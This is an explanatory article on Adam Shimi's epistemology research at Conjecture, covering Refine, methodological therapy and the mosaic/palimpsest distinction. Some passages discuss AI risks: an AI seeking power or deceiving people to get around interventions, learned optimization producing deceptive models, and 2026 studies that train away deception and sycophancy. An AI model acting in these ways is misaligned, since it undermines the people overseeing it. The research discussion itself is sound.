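# Adam Shimi at Conjecture and his research on the epistemology of AI alignment

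## What was Conjecture, and what did Adam Shimi do there?

Adam Shimi is a computer scientist who moved into AI alignment and specialised in studying how alignment researchers come to know things. In 2022 he joined Conjecture, a London startup, as an early employee. He led its three-person epistemology team and ran Refine, its incubator for new researchers.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, especially systems more capable than people. Connor Leahy, one of Conjecture's founders, asked in *Conjecture* (Leahy, 2024) how to make AGI systems "that want what you want", and added that nobody had a solution yet. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Leahy distinguished alignment from control, which he considered a far easier part of the same problem. Control meant knowing what a system can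 and cannot do, and having it do exactly what its users tell it. In 2022 the company described its work as alignment. By 2024 its declared aim was control, under a proposal named Cognitive Emulation.

Conceptual alignment research uses mainly argument and formal models to work out what the alignment problem is and how it could be solved. A conceptual researcher might ask when a system would behave well only to get through training, and what observations would rule that out. Prosaic alignment is the alignment of AI built with current machine-learning methods, without fundamentally new ones. Because the first term describes a way of working and the second a kind of AI, research can be both. Reasoning about large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) without running experiments is an example, and Conjecture planned a good deal of it. Shimi still sometimes contrasted the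 two. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he assured newcomers that they didn't need a machine-learning background, since they could learn the relevant part and work on something other than "pure prosaic alignment". He said they didn't need to master mathematics or philosophy either, because a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics.

For most philosophers, epistemology is the general theory of knowledge and justified belief. Shimi uses the word for the narrower, more practical study of how researchers produce knowledge, which draws on the history and philosophy of science and is meant to improve practice. In *Methodological Therapy*, Shimi (2022) described his team's aim as better "models of knowledge-production", which he expected to make the people who used them better and faster researchers. He and his colleagues therefore saw little use in some classic disputes,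 such as the debate over scientific realism, which concerns whether the unobservable things in successful theories really exist.

### From distributed computing to alignment

Shimi trained in theoretical computer science. He defended his doctoral thesis, *On the Power of Rounds*, in Toulouse on 14 December 2020. The thesis is about the Heard-Of model, a formal description of networked computers that work in rounds. The model tracks which machines each machine hears from in each round.

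By then he was already writing about alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $60,000 for him to spend a year on independent alignment research while he moved from theoretical computer science. Since mid-2020 he had been working with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who mentored him informally for about an hour a week. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, praised Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system acts in pursuit of goals. The review sorted the intuitions behind the idea into a usable taxonomy.

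Shimi's next plan was to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought the attempts would expose implicit assumptions. Shimi later set out to do something similar for research methods. Gleave also had reservations, because Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations and his record in AI safety was short. He noted that Shimi wanted a long-term place at an organisation and had found the search hard during the pandemic. Shimi had such a place a year after the fund's payout date.

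### The company at its launch

Conjecture (2022) announced its existence on 8 April 2022, saying it aimed to scale alignment research. The founders were Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour; Plural, an investor, lists them as chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer respectively. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source research collective that Leahy had co-founded and that trained and released large language models. Others, like Shimi, had been independent researchers. In November 2022, Conjecture (2022) counted three founders and five early employees at the start in March, though Leahy later remembered a group of seven.

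Conjecture was funded by venture capital, with backers including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. It chose to be a for-profit company with products on the market because it expected this to let it raise money quickly while leaving it free to expand its research. Appealing to more investors would also make it easier to choose those who supported its mission and to promise security to researchers whose ideas needed years to develop. The founders kept complete control of the company.

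Outsiders had doubts about this. The day after the announcement, Shimi opened a question-and-answer thread under his forum name, adamShimi (2022), *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, and Leahy answered most of the questions. One commenter, Ethan Perez, asked why an alignment group needed products at all. He argued that donors seemed to have plenty of money, that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race between AI companies.

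Leahy replied that the founders had wanted an investment of about eight digits quickly. Funders in the effective altruism movement, the usual source of alignment grants, did not generally give that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. Their money also came with more conditions than the venture capital did, which had surprised some of the founders. Largely separate teams would build the products as software services that used the company's internal models, so product work would take little away from research. As for the race, he thought existing AI capabilities could support far more products than anyone was making, so Conjecture could support itself without advancing the state of the art.

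A second commenter, Ofer, noted that the company's website called it an artificial general intelligence company, and asked how it would prove to firms pursuing AGI that it was not competing with them. Leahy conceded that the website's wording was overzealous and that he had no concrete proposal for a reliable signal. He could offer only a public commitment and conduct that matched it. This is a weak guarantee, and he asked readers for better ideas.

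Conjecture based its research plans on two beliefs. It assumed short timelines, meaning that AGI could arrive soon. Shimi, writing in September, judged his team's usefulness against a window of 5 to 15 years. Conjecture also generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI systems keep gaining abilities as developers train larger models with more data and computing power. If both beliefs are right, the first AGI will probably be developed from present systems, and prosaic alignment is the version of the problem that people will face.

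Conjecture published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work, but by default it disclosed nothing until an internal review had considered whether the information could do harm. Leahy thought some interpretability findings would almost certainly be dangerous to share, for example because they showed how to train models more efficiently.

### The three opening research directions

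One of Conjecture's three initial directions was a new frame for thinking about large language models. Researchers often discuss AI systems as agents that pursue goals, but Conjecture proposed to treat models like OpenAI's GPT series as simulators, which can produce many different coherent text processes, or simulacra. On this view, a model that continues a dialogue between a doctor and a patient simulates both, and neither character's wishes should be read as the model's own. The company hoped the frame would raise different questions about alignment and help it study how such models would change with scale.

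Another was scalable mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Conjecture wanted insights that would still hold for models with many billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its examples included finding and editing a single piece of factual knowledge inside a language model, and training one language model to label the neurons of another. Conjecture intended this work to provide tools for carrying out alignment proposals. It also wanted conceptual progress, since a problem discussed only in the abstract might look different once someone could point to it in a network.

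The remaining direction, the "history and philosophy of alignment", was the closest to Shimi's interests. The work was to map the different approaches to alignment, translate between them, explore ideas that the field had abandoned too quickly, and propose new ones. The goals were to help alignment research become "even more pluralist while still remaining productive", and to use historical patterns to put current paradigms and assumptions into perspective.

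The second half of that phrase is the hard part, because a field can become more pluralist just by tolerating more ideas, most of which may lead nowhere. To stay productive, it also needs a way to distinguish ideas that researchers dropped too early from those they were right to drop. The launch announcement did not provide one, but said that a series of posts on pluralism would follow.

### Why a company in a hurry would pay for this

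Conjecture supported work on the history of method even though it expected AGI within 5 to 15 years. Its stated reason was that bringing conceptual research, applied research and hosted independent researchers into one organisation would uncover promising bets that nobody else was making, get conceptual and experimental researchers to work together, and allow alignment research to grow.

Leahy wrote in Shimi's thread that in five years he wanted Conjecture to be able to take a billion dollars and turn it into many teams of 3 to 10 people working on parallel alignment bets, and to do so repeatedly. He expected talent to run short long before money did. Such a plan needs a large supply of research ideas, and the ideas have to differ from one another, or the extra teams add little. They could come from a map of the field that includes its neglected areas, or from an incubator for people with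 ideas of their own.

Leahy said Conjecture's agenda had "higher variance" than that of Redwood Research, the nonprofit lab Conjecture felt closest to, because it added "conceptual and meta-level research" (meta-level research is research about research). He was comfortable with the risk, arguing that a company that worked only on projects everyone already approved of would not be doing anything new or undervalued.

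This is a decent argument for making many bets, but it gives much less reason to include the history and philosophy of science among them. Shimi had to make that case. He thought that better models of knowledge-production would improve all alignment research, and that the benefits need not wait for a finished theory, because a capable researcher would gain something just from seeing their own aims and habits more clearly. But in September 2022, five months after the launch, he admitted that the team had so far failed to make its theory of impact clear, to outside reviewers or to itself. The biggest gap was the link between better models and the quick improvements needed if timelines were short. Until then, the work had rested largely on the general argument and on the founders' trust in the people doing it.

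That trust was company policy. When a commenter asked whether the conceptual research was supposed to yield products, Leahy wrote that nobody did it with a product in mind. He expected the commercial side to be easy, and he thought the best way to do fundamental research was to let good researchers follow their taste, with regular feedback from the rest of the team.

### Shimi's posts

When Conjecture launched, it named Shimi as the manager of a planned structure for hosting independent conceptual researchers with outside funding. The structure would include an incubator where newcomers could propose and develop their own research directions. The incubator became Refine, a three-month paid programme that took its first cohort in 2022.

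When someone in the thread asked whether less experienced people, such as student interns, could apply, Shimi said he would select mostly for the qualities of a promising independent researcher, above all proactivity, along with some excitement about sources of evidence that the field had not fully used. Experience in alignment could help, but it could also hurt if it left someone so committed to a view of the problem that they no longer explored unusual ideas. To bring newcomers up to speed, he would start with a lot of discussion and a map of alignment and its characteristic "mental moves" that he had been building for some months. Successful bets could grow into full research directions at Conjecture or elsewhere. Leahy added that the incubator was unrelated to the for-profit work, and that the company would not restrict what participants studied as long as it was useful and interesting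 to the alignment community.

Shimi also led the epistemology team, which by September 2022 consisted of him, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. In a post on methodological therapy, their plan to find and loosen researchers' unexamined habits of method, Shimi noted what each of them had contributed. He supplied the overall perspective and the metaphor of therapy, which he took from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Teixeira turned the team's attention to the patterns actually present in researchers' minds, and to interviews as a way of finding them. Clothiaux widened the range of alternatives, for example to more ways of doing experiments, and brought in much of the scholarly literature. Teixeira gives his former job at Conjecture as "Applied epistemologist and Research Engineer", so at least one member of the team also had a technical role.

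With only three people, the team had to prioritize, and it chose to help established researchers before newcomers. It expected that tools good enough for established researchers would later serve as a basis for tools for newcomers. Its first trial partners were Conjecture's own interpretability team and the participants in Refine. In November, after Refine's first cohort had finished, Shimi announced that he did not plan to run a second. One reason he gave, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, was that he considered the epistemology team's research "far more fundamental and neglected than field-building".

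## Why did Shimi think alignment research needed a study of its own methods?

Shimi worked out the basic argument before he joined Conjecture. He opened *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021) by asking readers to imagine having to cure a disease that had not appeared yet, with no patients to examine or test drugs on. He thought alignment looked even more hopeless, since the problem would come from a technology nobody had built.

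Shimi used the term "epistemic strategies" for ways of producing knowledge. The main one in science is to make a claim about the world and test it against observation. Engineers facing an unfamiliar problem often tinker: they try the best solution they can think of, see how it fails, and correct it. Both strategies require access to the thing being studied or built. In 2021 a researcher could run a sound experiment on a language model, but to learn anything about AGI from it, they also had to argue that the model resembled AGI in the relevant way, and they couldn't test that argument by experiment. Tinkering had a further problem, because AGI might be dangerous enough to allow only one attempt.

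Shimi wanted alignment researchers to keep borrowing methods from science and engineering, but he argued that, unlike most scientists, they couldn't use these methods without thinking much about why they work. He concluded that these methods deserved no automatic priority, that the field should also use every other strategy it could find, and that researchers should make their strategies explicit so that others could examine them. He blamed several of the field's disputes on the failure to do this. Some machine-learning researchers assumed that methods from science and engineering would automatically produce useful alignment work. Some critics dismissed conceptual work as too informal, while others dismissed applied work just because it used current models.

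### Strategies from theoretical computer science

Shimi took his examples of other strategies from his old field. One concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of final goals would give an AI reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving itself. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for simple mathematical models of decision-making. They took a goal, swapped around which states of the world earned which rewards, and showed that under certain symmetries most of the resulting goals favour seeking power. Neither argument covers how people choose goals for an AI, so it isn't obvious why anyone should worry.

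Shimi answered with an analogy to smoothed analysis. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints, takes exponentially long on some inputs but runs fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by averaging the running time over small random changes to each input, then taking the worst of those averages. The slow inputs are isolated, so a slight change to one usually makes the algorithm run fast. If safe goals are isolated in the same way, anyone who specifies one slightly wrong will probably end up with an unsafe one. Shimi also used the analogy to find weak points in the argument. People might choose goals in a way that targets the isolated safe ones, or Turner's swaps might be too drastic to represent a small mistake. The second is a serious gap, because a swap can turn a goal into something quite unlike the original.

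Another example comes from P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Complexity theorists have proved that three families of techniques can't settle it by themselves. They call these results barriers, and use them to discard hopeless proof attempts early. Shimi thought Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's competence does not determine its goals, served the same purpose in alignment. Newcomers often argue that a sufficiently capable AI would understand what people want and therefore do it. The thesis reminds researchers that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. This seems to be how people use the thesis, but it is a philosophical argument and the barriers are theorems, so it can't rule out ideas with the same certainty.

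Readers from other fields doubted that alignment was so unusual. An experimental neuroscientist wrote that people who study brains aren't sure which questions to ask either. Shimi agreed that almost every discipline uses strategies beyond the textbook one, but thought alignment researchers were worse off, like people trying to cure a brain disease with access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. Someone who had studied the early universe as a doctoral student pointed out that cosmologists can't observe or experiment on it, but had no lessons to pass on because colleagues had mostly relied on intuition.

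A commenter trained in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to guarantee how software behaves, objected to the account of engineering. The commenter argued that modern engineers design bridges by calculation rather than tinkering, and that AI researchers could likewise design systems with provable safety properties. Shimi, who had done his doctorate in a formal methods lab, replied that bridge-builders can calculate because they already have the physics. He added that verification is slow (two years for one compiler) and needs a precise specification of what the system should do. He thought producing that specification for alignment was about as hard as proving P ≠ NP. The commenter had meant writing a program and its proof together, rather than checking finished code. That might save time, but the designer would still need the specification.

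### Six assumptions that alignment researchers can't make

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (June 2022), Shimi gave a more exact account of what the field lacked, listing six simplifying assumptions that other sciences rely on. Much of the list depends on the idea of optimization, by which he meant pushing the world towards some set of states. Epistemological vigilance is the habit of bringing such hidden assumptions to light and checking them. Shimi took the term from the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had borrowed it from Bachelard. He gave the example of sociologists who ask children to sort their play into three categories chosen in advance, then treat the result as confirming the categories.

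Boundedness is the assumption that a problem has limits people can estimate. An engineer designs a bridge for a certain range of forces, and a cryptographer assumes an attacker with limited computing power. Nobody knew a comparable limit on what a future AI could do, apart from the laws of physics. Shimi accepted three responses: solving the problem without assuming a limit, finding a real limit, or enforcing one. He objected to assuming a limit just because it made a proof possible.

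Direct access means that researchers can observe and experiment on the thing they study. Alignment researchers didn't have it because AGI didn't exist yet, just as geologists often don't because the events they study are in the past. Waiting to study AGI until it existed would rely on iteration, the assumption that people can fail safely and try again. During the Apollo programme, engines blew up and metal sheets warped, and engineers kept testing and fixing them until they held. People won't be able to do the same with a powerful AI if its first failure is a catastrophe.

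Shimi used the term relaxed ergodicity for the assumption that averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. This works for gas molecules in a box but fails when something pushes hard towards outcomes that would almost never occur by chance, because the average gave those outcomes almost no weight. Closedness is the assumption that researchers can study a phenomenon in isolation. It often fails in computer security, where an attacker may break a system that is secure on paper by measuring the processor's power consumption, which the designers left out of their model.

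The remaining assumption, which Shimi named Newtonian, is that a system responds to interventions straightforwardly enough for people to predict the results. Cancer often violates this assumption. A drug that blocks some of a tumour's signalling pathways may fail because the cancer adapts and relies on the others. Shimi feared that an AI might similarly respond to an intervention by finding another way to reach the same result, for example by deceiving people.

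Shimi admitted that this was the assumption he had named and described least well. RobertKirk, a commenter, thought the description mixed two ideas. One was that AI training and the world form a complex system, where interventions have unforeseen effects. The other was that strong optimization finds any path still open, so closing only some is useless, or harmful if the remaining ones are worse. Kirk suggested a name along the lines of "predictable responses". Shimi replied that the assumption was basically that people can predict an intervention's result without understanding the mechanism in detail. He said that someone at Conjecture had already proposed "linear", but that Newtonian physics isn't linear.

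Shimi's definition covers both of Kirk's ideas, but they call for different remedies. Better models help with a complex system, whereas a strong optimizer will keep searching for another path until someone removes its incentive to search.

Shimi thought alignment was unique because all six assumptions failed there together. He did not claim to have discovered the individual assumptions, each of which also fails in some other field. The list looks stronger than it is, because most of the failures have the same cause, the arrival of an AI that can change the world much more powerfully than people can. If that premise is wrong, so are most of the claimed failures. Conjecture expected every assumption to fail by default, but Shimi asked readers only to argue for an assumption before relying on it.

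A month later he isolated the shared premise and named it unbounded atomic optimization, in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). Unbounded means finite but without a known limit. Atomic is a term from distributed computing for an operation that no other process can observe half-finished, and Shimi used it for optimization that people can't in practice interrupt. He gave three reasons why they might be unable to: computers work faster than their supervisors, competition rewards developers for building systems they don't understand, and stopping might require an agreement among parties who would each benefit from breaking it.

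He gave the example of an AI told to raise paperclip production in the United States to 20 billion a year, about twice the output at the time. The AI could do this by modest means. But if it also had to make success nearly certain and permanent, it would have a reason to keep securing its position, in the extreme case by restructuring the Earth to make paperclips.

Shimi argued that this general danger is at least as probable as any specific story about how AI goes wrong, because each story is one way for it to happen. This logic is sound, but extra stories add little to the probability if they all depend on people being unable to intervene in time. Shimi conceded that the concept assumes alignment is difficult. He also conceded that AI might improve slowly enough for people to adapt, although he suspected this was wishful thinking.

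### Methodological therapy

An alignment researcher could accept all of this and still not know what to do differently, so Shimi's team interviewed John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski and Steve Byrnes, as well as Conjecture's own researchers and the participants in Refine. The team asked about bottlenecks and how people spent their time. Interviewees often described four activities as difficult and resource-intensive. They mentioned running experiments most, followed by formalizing intuitions, unifying separate insights into a coherent frame, and proving theorems.

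In his September 2022 post on methodological therapy, which he labelled a palimpsest, Shimi suggested that researchers might be able to skip these activities altogether, rather than need help doing them faster. For each activity, he found a historical case in which people had managed without it.

| Costly activity | Who managed without it | What they used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Running new experiments | Einstein, on special and general relativity | Known laws of physics, which already summarised earlier data |
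| Formalizing intuitions | Faraday, on the principles of electromagnetism | Careful experiments and pictures of lines of force |
| Unifying insights | The creators of the International Temperature Scale | Interpolation between 14 scales and ranges |
| Proving theorems | Complexity theorists, on P ≠ NP | Connections with many other problems |

Shimi thought researchers overlooked such alternatives because of cached methodologies, patterns for how research should proceed that people follow by habit and no longer question. Someone may believe, for instance, that proof is the only way to learn whether a statement is true, or that experiments serve only to refute hypotheses, and so miss the value of exploratory experiments. Bachelard called such ingrained patterns epistemological obstacles, and thought that science advanced when people exposed and reshaped them. Einstein, for example, had to give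 up an unexamined notion of simultaneity to arrive at relativity. Bachelard compared this process to psychoanalysis, which is why Shimi's plan included therapy.

Nobody had proved P ≠ NP when Shimi wrote, but most complexity theorists believed it, partly because of results about approximate solutions. One example is a puzzle made of many conditions, each of which names three yes-or-no choices and is satisfied if at least one of them is right. A random guess fails a condition only when all three are wrong, so on average it satisfies seven eighths of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved that if an efficient algorithm could guarantee any fixed improvement on seven eighths, even just for puzzles with a perfect solution, then P would equal NP. Researchers have looked for better algorithms for this problem and many related ones with similar thresholds. If P equalled NP, one might expect them to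 have passed one of these thresholds by now, but their best algorithms only reach them.

This is good evidence for a statement that has not been proved, but it consists largely of proofs of other theorems, in a mature field where the results connect. In the remaining cases, too, researchers could do without one method because they had something else to rely on. Faraday worked without formalism by running experiments, and Einstein worked without new experiments by reasoning from reliable laws that earlier physicists had found, but alignment researchers had no such laws for AGI.

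A commenter made much the same objection, noting that every example used at least one of the four activities and that physicists often divide the activities among themselves. Shimi answered that he had only meant to challenge the belief that science always requires a given activity. The commenter accepted this but thought it was obvious, unless a lot of science consists of people copying procedures they don't understand.

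Even the narrower claim needs care, because one person's success without experiments doesn't show how often others fail that way. Shimi included a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had discussed Einstein's feat and told readers to remember "all the famous historical cases where attempted armchair reasoning lost". The history is a reason for researchers to ask whether an expensive experiment is necessary. To answer, they would need to know which conditions made the shortcut work and whether those conditions hold for their problem.

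Shimi's six framing questions were partly meant to supply this:

- What is the researcher trying to accomplish?
- Which cached methodologies do they follow?
- How did scientists and inventors in the past achieve similar aims?
- What did each methodology allow people to do, and where did it fail?
- What purpose does the researcher's present habit serve?
- What harm could come from exposing or replacing it?

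Another commenter thought a new method would rarely be better in every respect, because the rest of a researcher's work adapts to the old one. The commenter suggested experimenting on newcomers, who had less to lose. Shimi replied that methods would be replaced late in the process, after the team had shown people their habits and some alternatives. He added that established researchers had a track record, which would make it easier to see whether the therapy was helping.

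Shimi responded to the worry that such help would come too late by arguing that even one or two answers would be useful, and that big advances in science often come from relatively small changes in method. The second claim may be true, but examples of it have the same weakness as the four cases, since few people record the small changes that didn't lead to advances. The plan included no example of a researcher who had already worked faster because of the therapy.

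### How much of the problem can researchers now observe?

Shimi's 2021 argument began from the premise that neither the problem nor the technology existed, a premise that has become much less true. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures they could measure in existing models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce one failure at a time in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

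Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods and the humans couldn't, and because their winning method was the best of roughly 150. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, a result that bears more directly on Shimi's plans.

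This kind of tinkering works for these failures, although Shimi thought alignment researchers couldn't rely on it. It works on larger models too. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Researchers who can already measure a failure and safely try again have little need for a historian of science.

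Shimi's objection still applies to the step from today's models to later ones. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their agents also need a benchmark, and a failure may not have one if it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build it. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a system that isn't aligned.

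Choosing what to work on is one such task, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models do it. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time for judgements they held with strong confidence after it. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, on which estimated agreement was 77%. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of these pairs, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

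A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Some of the disagreement was trivial, as when one person had misread the text. Even so, the low initial agreement among experienced researchers supports Shimi's complaint that it is hard to tell which alignment research is making progress. Agreement rose after discussion, which gives his remedy some support, since a simple change of procedure seems to have brought the experts closer together. However, part of the rise came from setting aside the judgements they were less sure of, and researchers who agree about a proposal can still be wrong about whether it would work.

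## What are mosaics and palimpsests, and does the distinction hold?

Two months before he published his plan for methodological therapy, Shimi wrote that he had a bad research habit of trying to produce work with a clean structure planned from the start, although he thought best by rewriting. In *Mosaic and Palimpsests*, Shimi (2022) turned this into a general distinction. In a mosaic, each new piece of research fits a structure fixed in advance, while in a palimpsest it rewrites an earlier attempt. He developed the idea from *Old Masters and Young Geniuses*, a book about painters by the economist David Galenson.

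### Galenson's young geniuses and old masters

Galenson divides innovators into two types. Conceptual innovators know what they want to make and plan it in detail before they start. Their most important work usually comes early, before habit makes it hard to break the rules. Pablo Picasso made more than 400 studies for *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which opened the way to Cubism when he was 26. Experimental innovators have vague goals and work by trial and error, so their best work tends to come late. Paul Cézanne once spent a month on a single still life, changing its colours and shapes almost every day. At 67, a month before he died, he wrote that he was still making slow progress.

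Galenson (2003) used auction prices to estimate when painters did their best work. *The Life Cycles of Modern Artists* uses sales from 1970 to 1997 to estimate how the price of a painting varied with the artist's age when they painted it, allowing for size, material and date of sale. A Cézanne from age 67 was worth about 15 times as much as one of the same size from age 26, while a Picasso from age 26 was worth more than four times as much as one from age 67.

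Collectors might have odd tastes, so Galenson (2003), in *The Two Life Cycles of Human Creativity*, also counted the illustrations in 33 English-language textbooks. The most illustrations again came from the year Cézanne was 67 and the year Picasso was 26, and Galenson found the same in 31 French books. He went on to study more than 125 modern painters. A painter's peak was nearly always the same whether measured by prices or by textbook illustrations, and painters who worked experimentally nearly always peaked later.

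The agreement between prices and textbooks is good evidence about when these painters peaked, even if scholars and collectors influence each other. The evidence linking those peaks to working methods is weaker, because Galenson sorted the painters himself. In the lecture *Old masters and young geniuses*, Galenson (2009) recalled that he began by asking why some artists' late paintings sold for more than their early ones, and arrived at the two types while looking for an explanation. Someone who already knows that a painter peaked late can easily find signs of trial and error in that painter's methods.

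In *Artistic styles*, Hellmanzik (2009) tested the link differently. She estimated peak ages from about 29,000 auctioned paintings by 214 artists, and used a dictionary of art to assign 133 of the artists to movements. Artists in movements that she thought had contributed new concepts peaked later, the Cubists at about 33 and the Surrealists at about 38, than the Fauves, who in her view had mainly developed technique and who peaked at about 26. Galenson's theory predicts the opposite. She also cited a study by Victor Ginsburgh and Sheila Weyers, who found that conceptual painters born between 1450 and 1634 did not peak early.

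Part of this dispute is about how to classify artists. Galenson counts Henri Matisse, the best-known of the Fauves, as conceptual, and if the other Fauves were too, their early peak supports him. Abstract Expressionism is harder for him to explain. He counts Jackson Pollock, Mark Rothko and Willem de Kooning as experimental, but Hellmanzik estimated that artists in their movement peaked at about age 30, slightly earlier than the Cubists. An average for a whole movement can hide large differences between its members, so her results don't refute Galenson. But they make his two life cycles less certain than his observation that some artists plan and others search, which is the part Shimi wanted.

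### From painters to research

Shimi had three objections to using Galenson's types for conceptual alignment research. He thought they were too closely tied to art. Galenson contrasts artists who communicate ideas with artists who try to show what they see, and Shimi couldn't tell how that contrast would apply to a mathematician. Galenson did apply the types to economists, counting theorists, who reason from assumptions, as conceptual and those who work up from data as experimental. But that division would put nearly every conceptual alignment researcher in the same group.

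Shimi also thought Galenson relied too heavily on planning. Historians can count a painter's preparatory drawings, but a research result seldom shows how much preparation went into it, and almost all researchers prepare in some way. Finally, he objected to sorting people at all. Galenson concluded that the kind of creativity depends on the person, not the activity. Shimi considered people too complicated to classify this way and gave himself as an example, since he worked with abstract ideas like a conceptual innovator but kept revising and doubting them like an experimental one.

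He therefore kept only the contrast between confident structure and hesitant iteration, and applied it to research works instead of researchers.

Shimi defined a mosaic as a set of works that share one "simple, explicit, preordained structure". New works build on earlier ones and leave them in place, like tiles added to a picture. The structure can be as small as the assumptions and framing for one subproblem, or as large as a whole paradigm. A set can be a mosaic before it is complete.

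A palimpsest is a set of research works that follows "a process of iteration without clear initial vision". Later works refine, correct or completely change the first attempt, because the author is trying to capture an intuition that no version has yet expressed properly. Shimi took the name from the medieval manuscripts that monks wrote over.

As a quick test, a set of works looks like a mosaic if the old work stays in place and supports the new work, and like a palimpsest if the new work replaces it. But the definitions also depend on whether the structure was "preordained" or the author lacked a clear vision, and finished works rarely show what the author had in mind at the start. Shimi had criticised Galenson for relying on this kind of information.

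### Who makes which

Shimi's clearest example of a mosaic was the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on rationality and AI. The essays build on one another, often implicitly, and are consistent with his earlier and later writing. Shimi also listed Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds would learn many of the same high-level concepts because of the world's structure. He added two mathematical frameworks by Scott Garrabrant: Cartesian Frames, which describes how an agent and its environment interact, and Finite Factored Sets, which deals with time and causation. His last example was Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*.

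Shimi's main example of a palimpsest was the work of Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano's many blog posts return to the same few topics, each time from a slightly different angle or with a correction to the previous version. One such topic is amplification, in which a person supervises a powerful AI with the help of other AI systems. Shimi thought this repeated revision partly explained why people find Christiano hard to read. In most of his posts and papers, Christiano assumes the reader has absorbed the earlier versions, and doesn't give a self-contained, current account of his approach. Shimi found that the writing is clear and direct for readers who know those versions.

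Shimi placed Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism between the two. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly, and most of its results fit into one structure. However, Shimi believed that Kosoy and her collaborator, known as Diffractor, had found many of its results without planning to, and that such results could still change the aims of the research.

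### Two hard cases

Shimi said the list reflected his own interpretation and invited the researchers on it to object. Byrnes, who studies how to align an AI that works like a human brain, objected to being placed with the mosaics. He found the placement funny because he had been rewriting the same ideas about neuroscience and AGI since he first took an interest in them, each time, he hoped, with fewer mistakes and a better framing. He described his second post on neuroscience as a very confused draft of material he had rewritten only two months earlier and expected to rewrite again.

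Shimi accepted the correction and moved Byrnes to the palimpsest list. In his reply, collected in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*, he explained that he had taken Byrnes's agenda for a mosaic because it looked far more explicit and precise than Christiano's or Hubinger's. He now thought Byrnes made palimpsests but was unusually good at giving the current version a clear structure.

Hubinger was a hard case for the opposite reason. He had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about how training could produce a model that pursues goals of its own. Shimi admitted that the paper looks like a mosaic, but he listed Hubinger with the palimpsests. Shimi had worked with Hubinger and knew that he revised his ideas a lot and encouraged others to do so. Hubinger had also changed how he framed several points in the paper, while keeping its focus on deceptive AI.

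Byrnes's and Hubinger's written work both suggested a mosaic, but Shimi decided against that label because of what he knew about their processes, which he had learned from Byrnes himself and from talking to Hubinger. A reader who had only the works would probably have misclassified both researchers, which is a serious problem for a distinction that was supposed to be about outputs.

Shimi noted in a footnote that his examples of mosaics were mostly specific works, whereas he found palimpsests hard to separate from everything else their authors had written, so his list of palimpsests is nearly a list of people. This doesn't contradict him, since he had allowed that individuals could lean towards one shape, but it means he only partly moved away from Galenson's focus on people.

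The distinction is more useful for describing how a body of work changes over the years. With it in mind, a reader of Christiano can look for the latest version and expect it to replace earlier ones, while a reader of Yudkowsky can start at the beginning. It works badly as a label for a single paper, since the newest layer of a palimpsest can look exactly like a mosaic. Shimi also suggested that mosaics might need palimpsests to come first. If this is usually true, the two are often stages in developing one idea, and whether someone seems to make mosaics may depend on how many drafts they publish.

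### Productive mistakes

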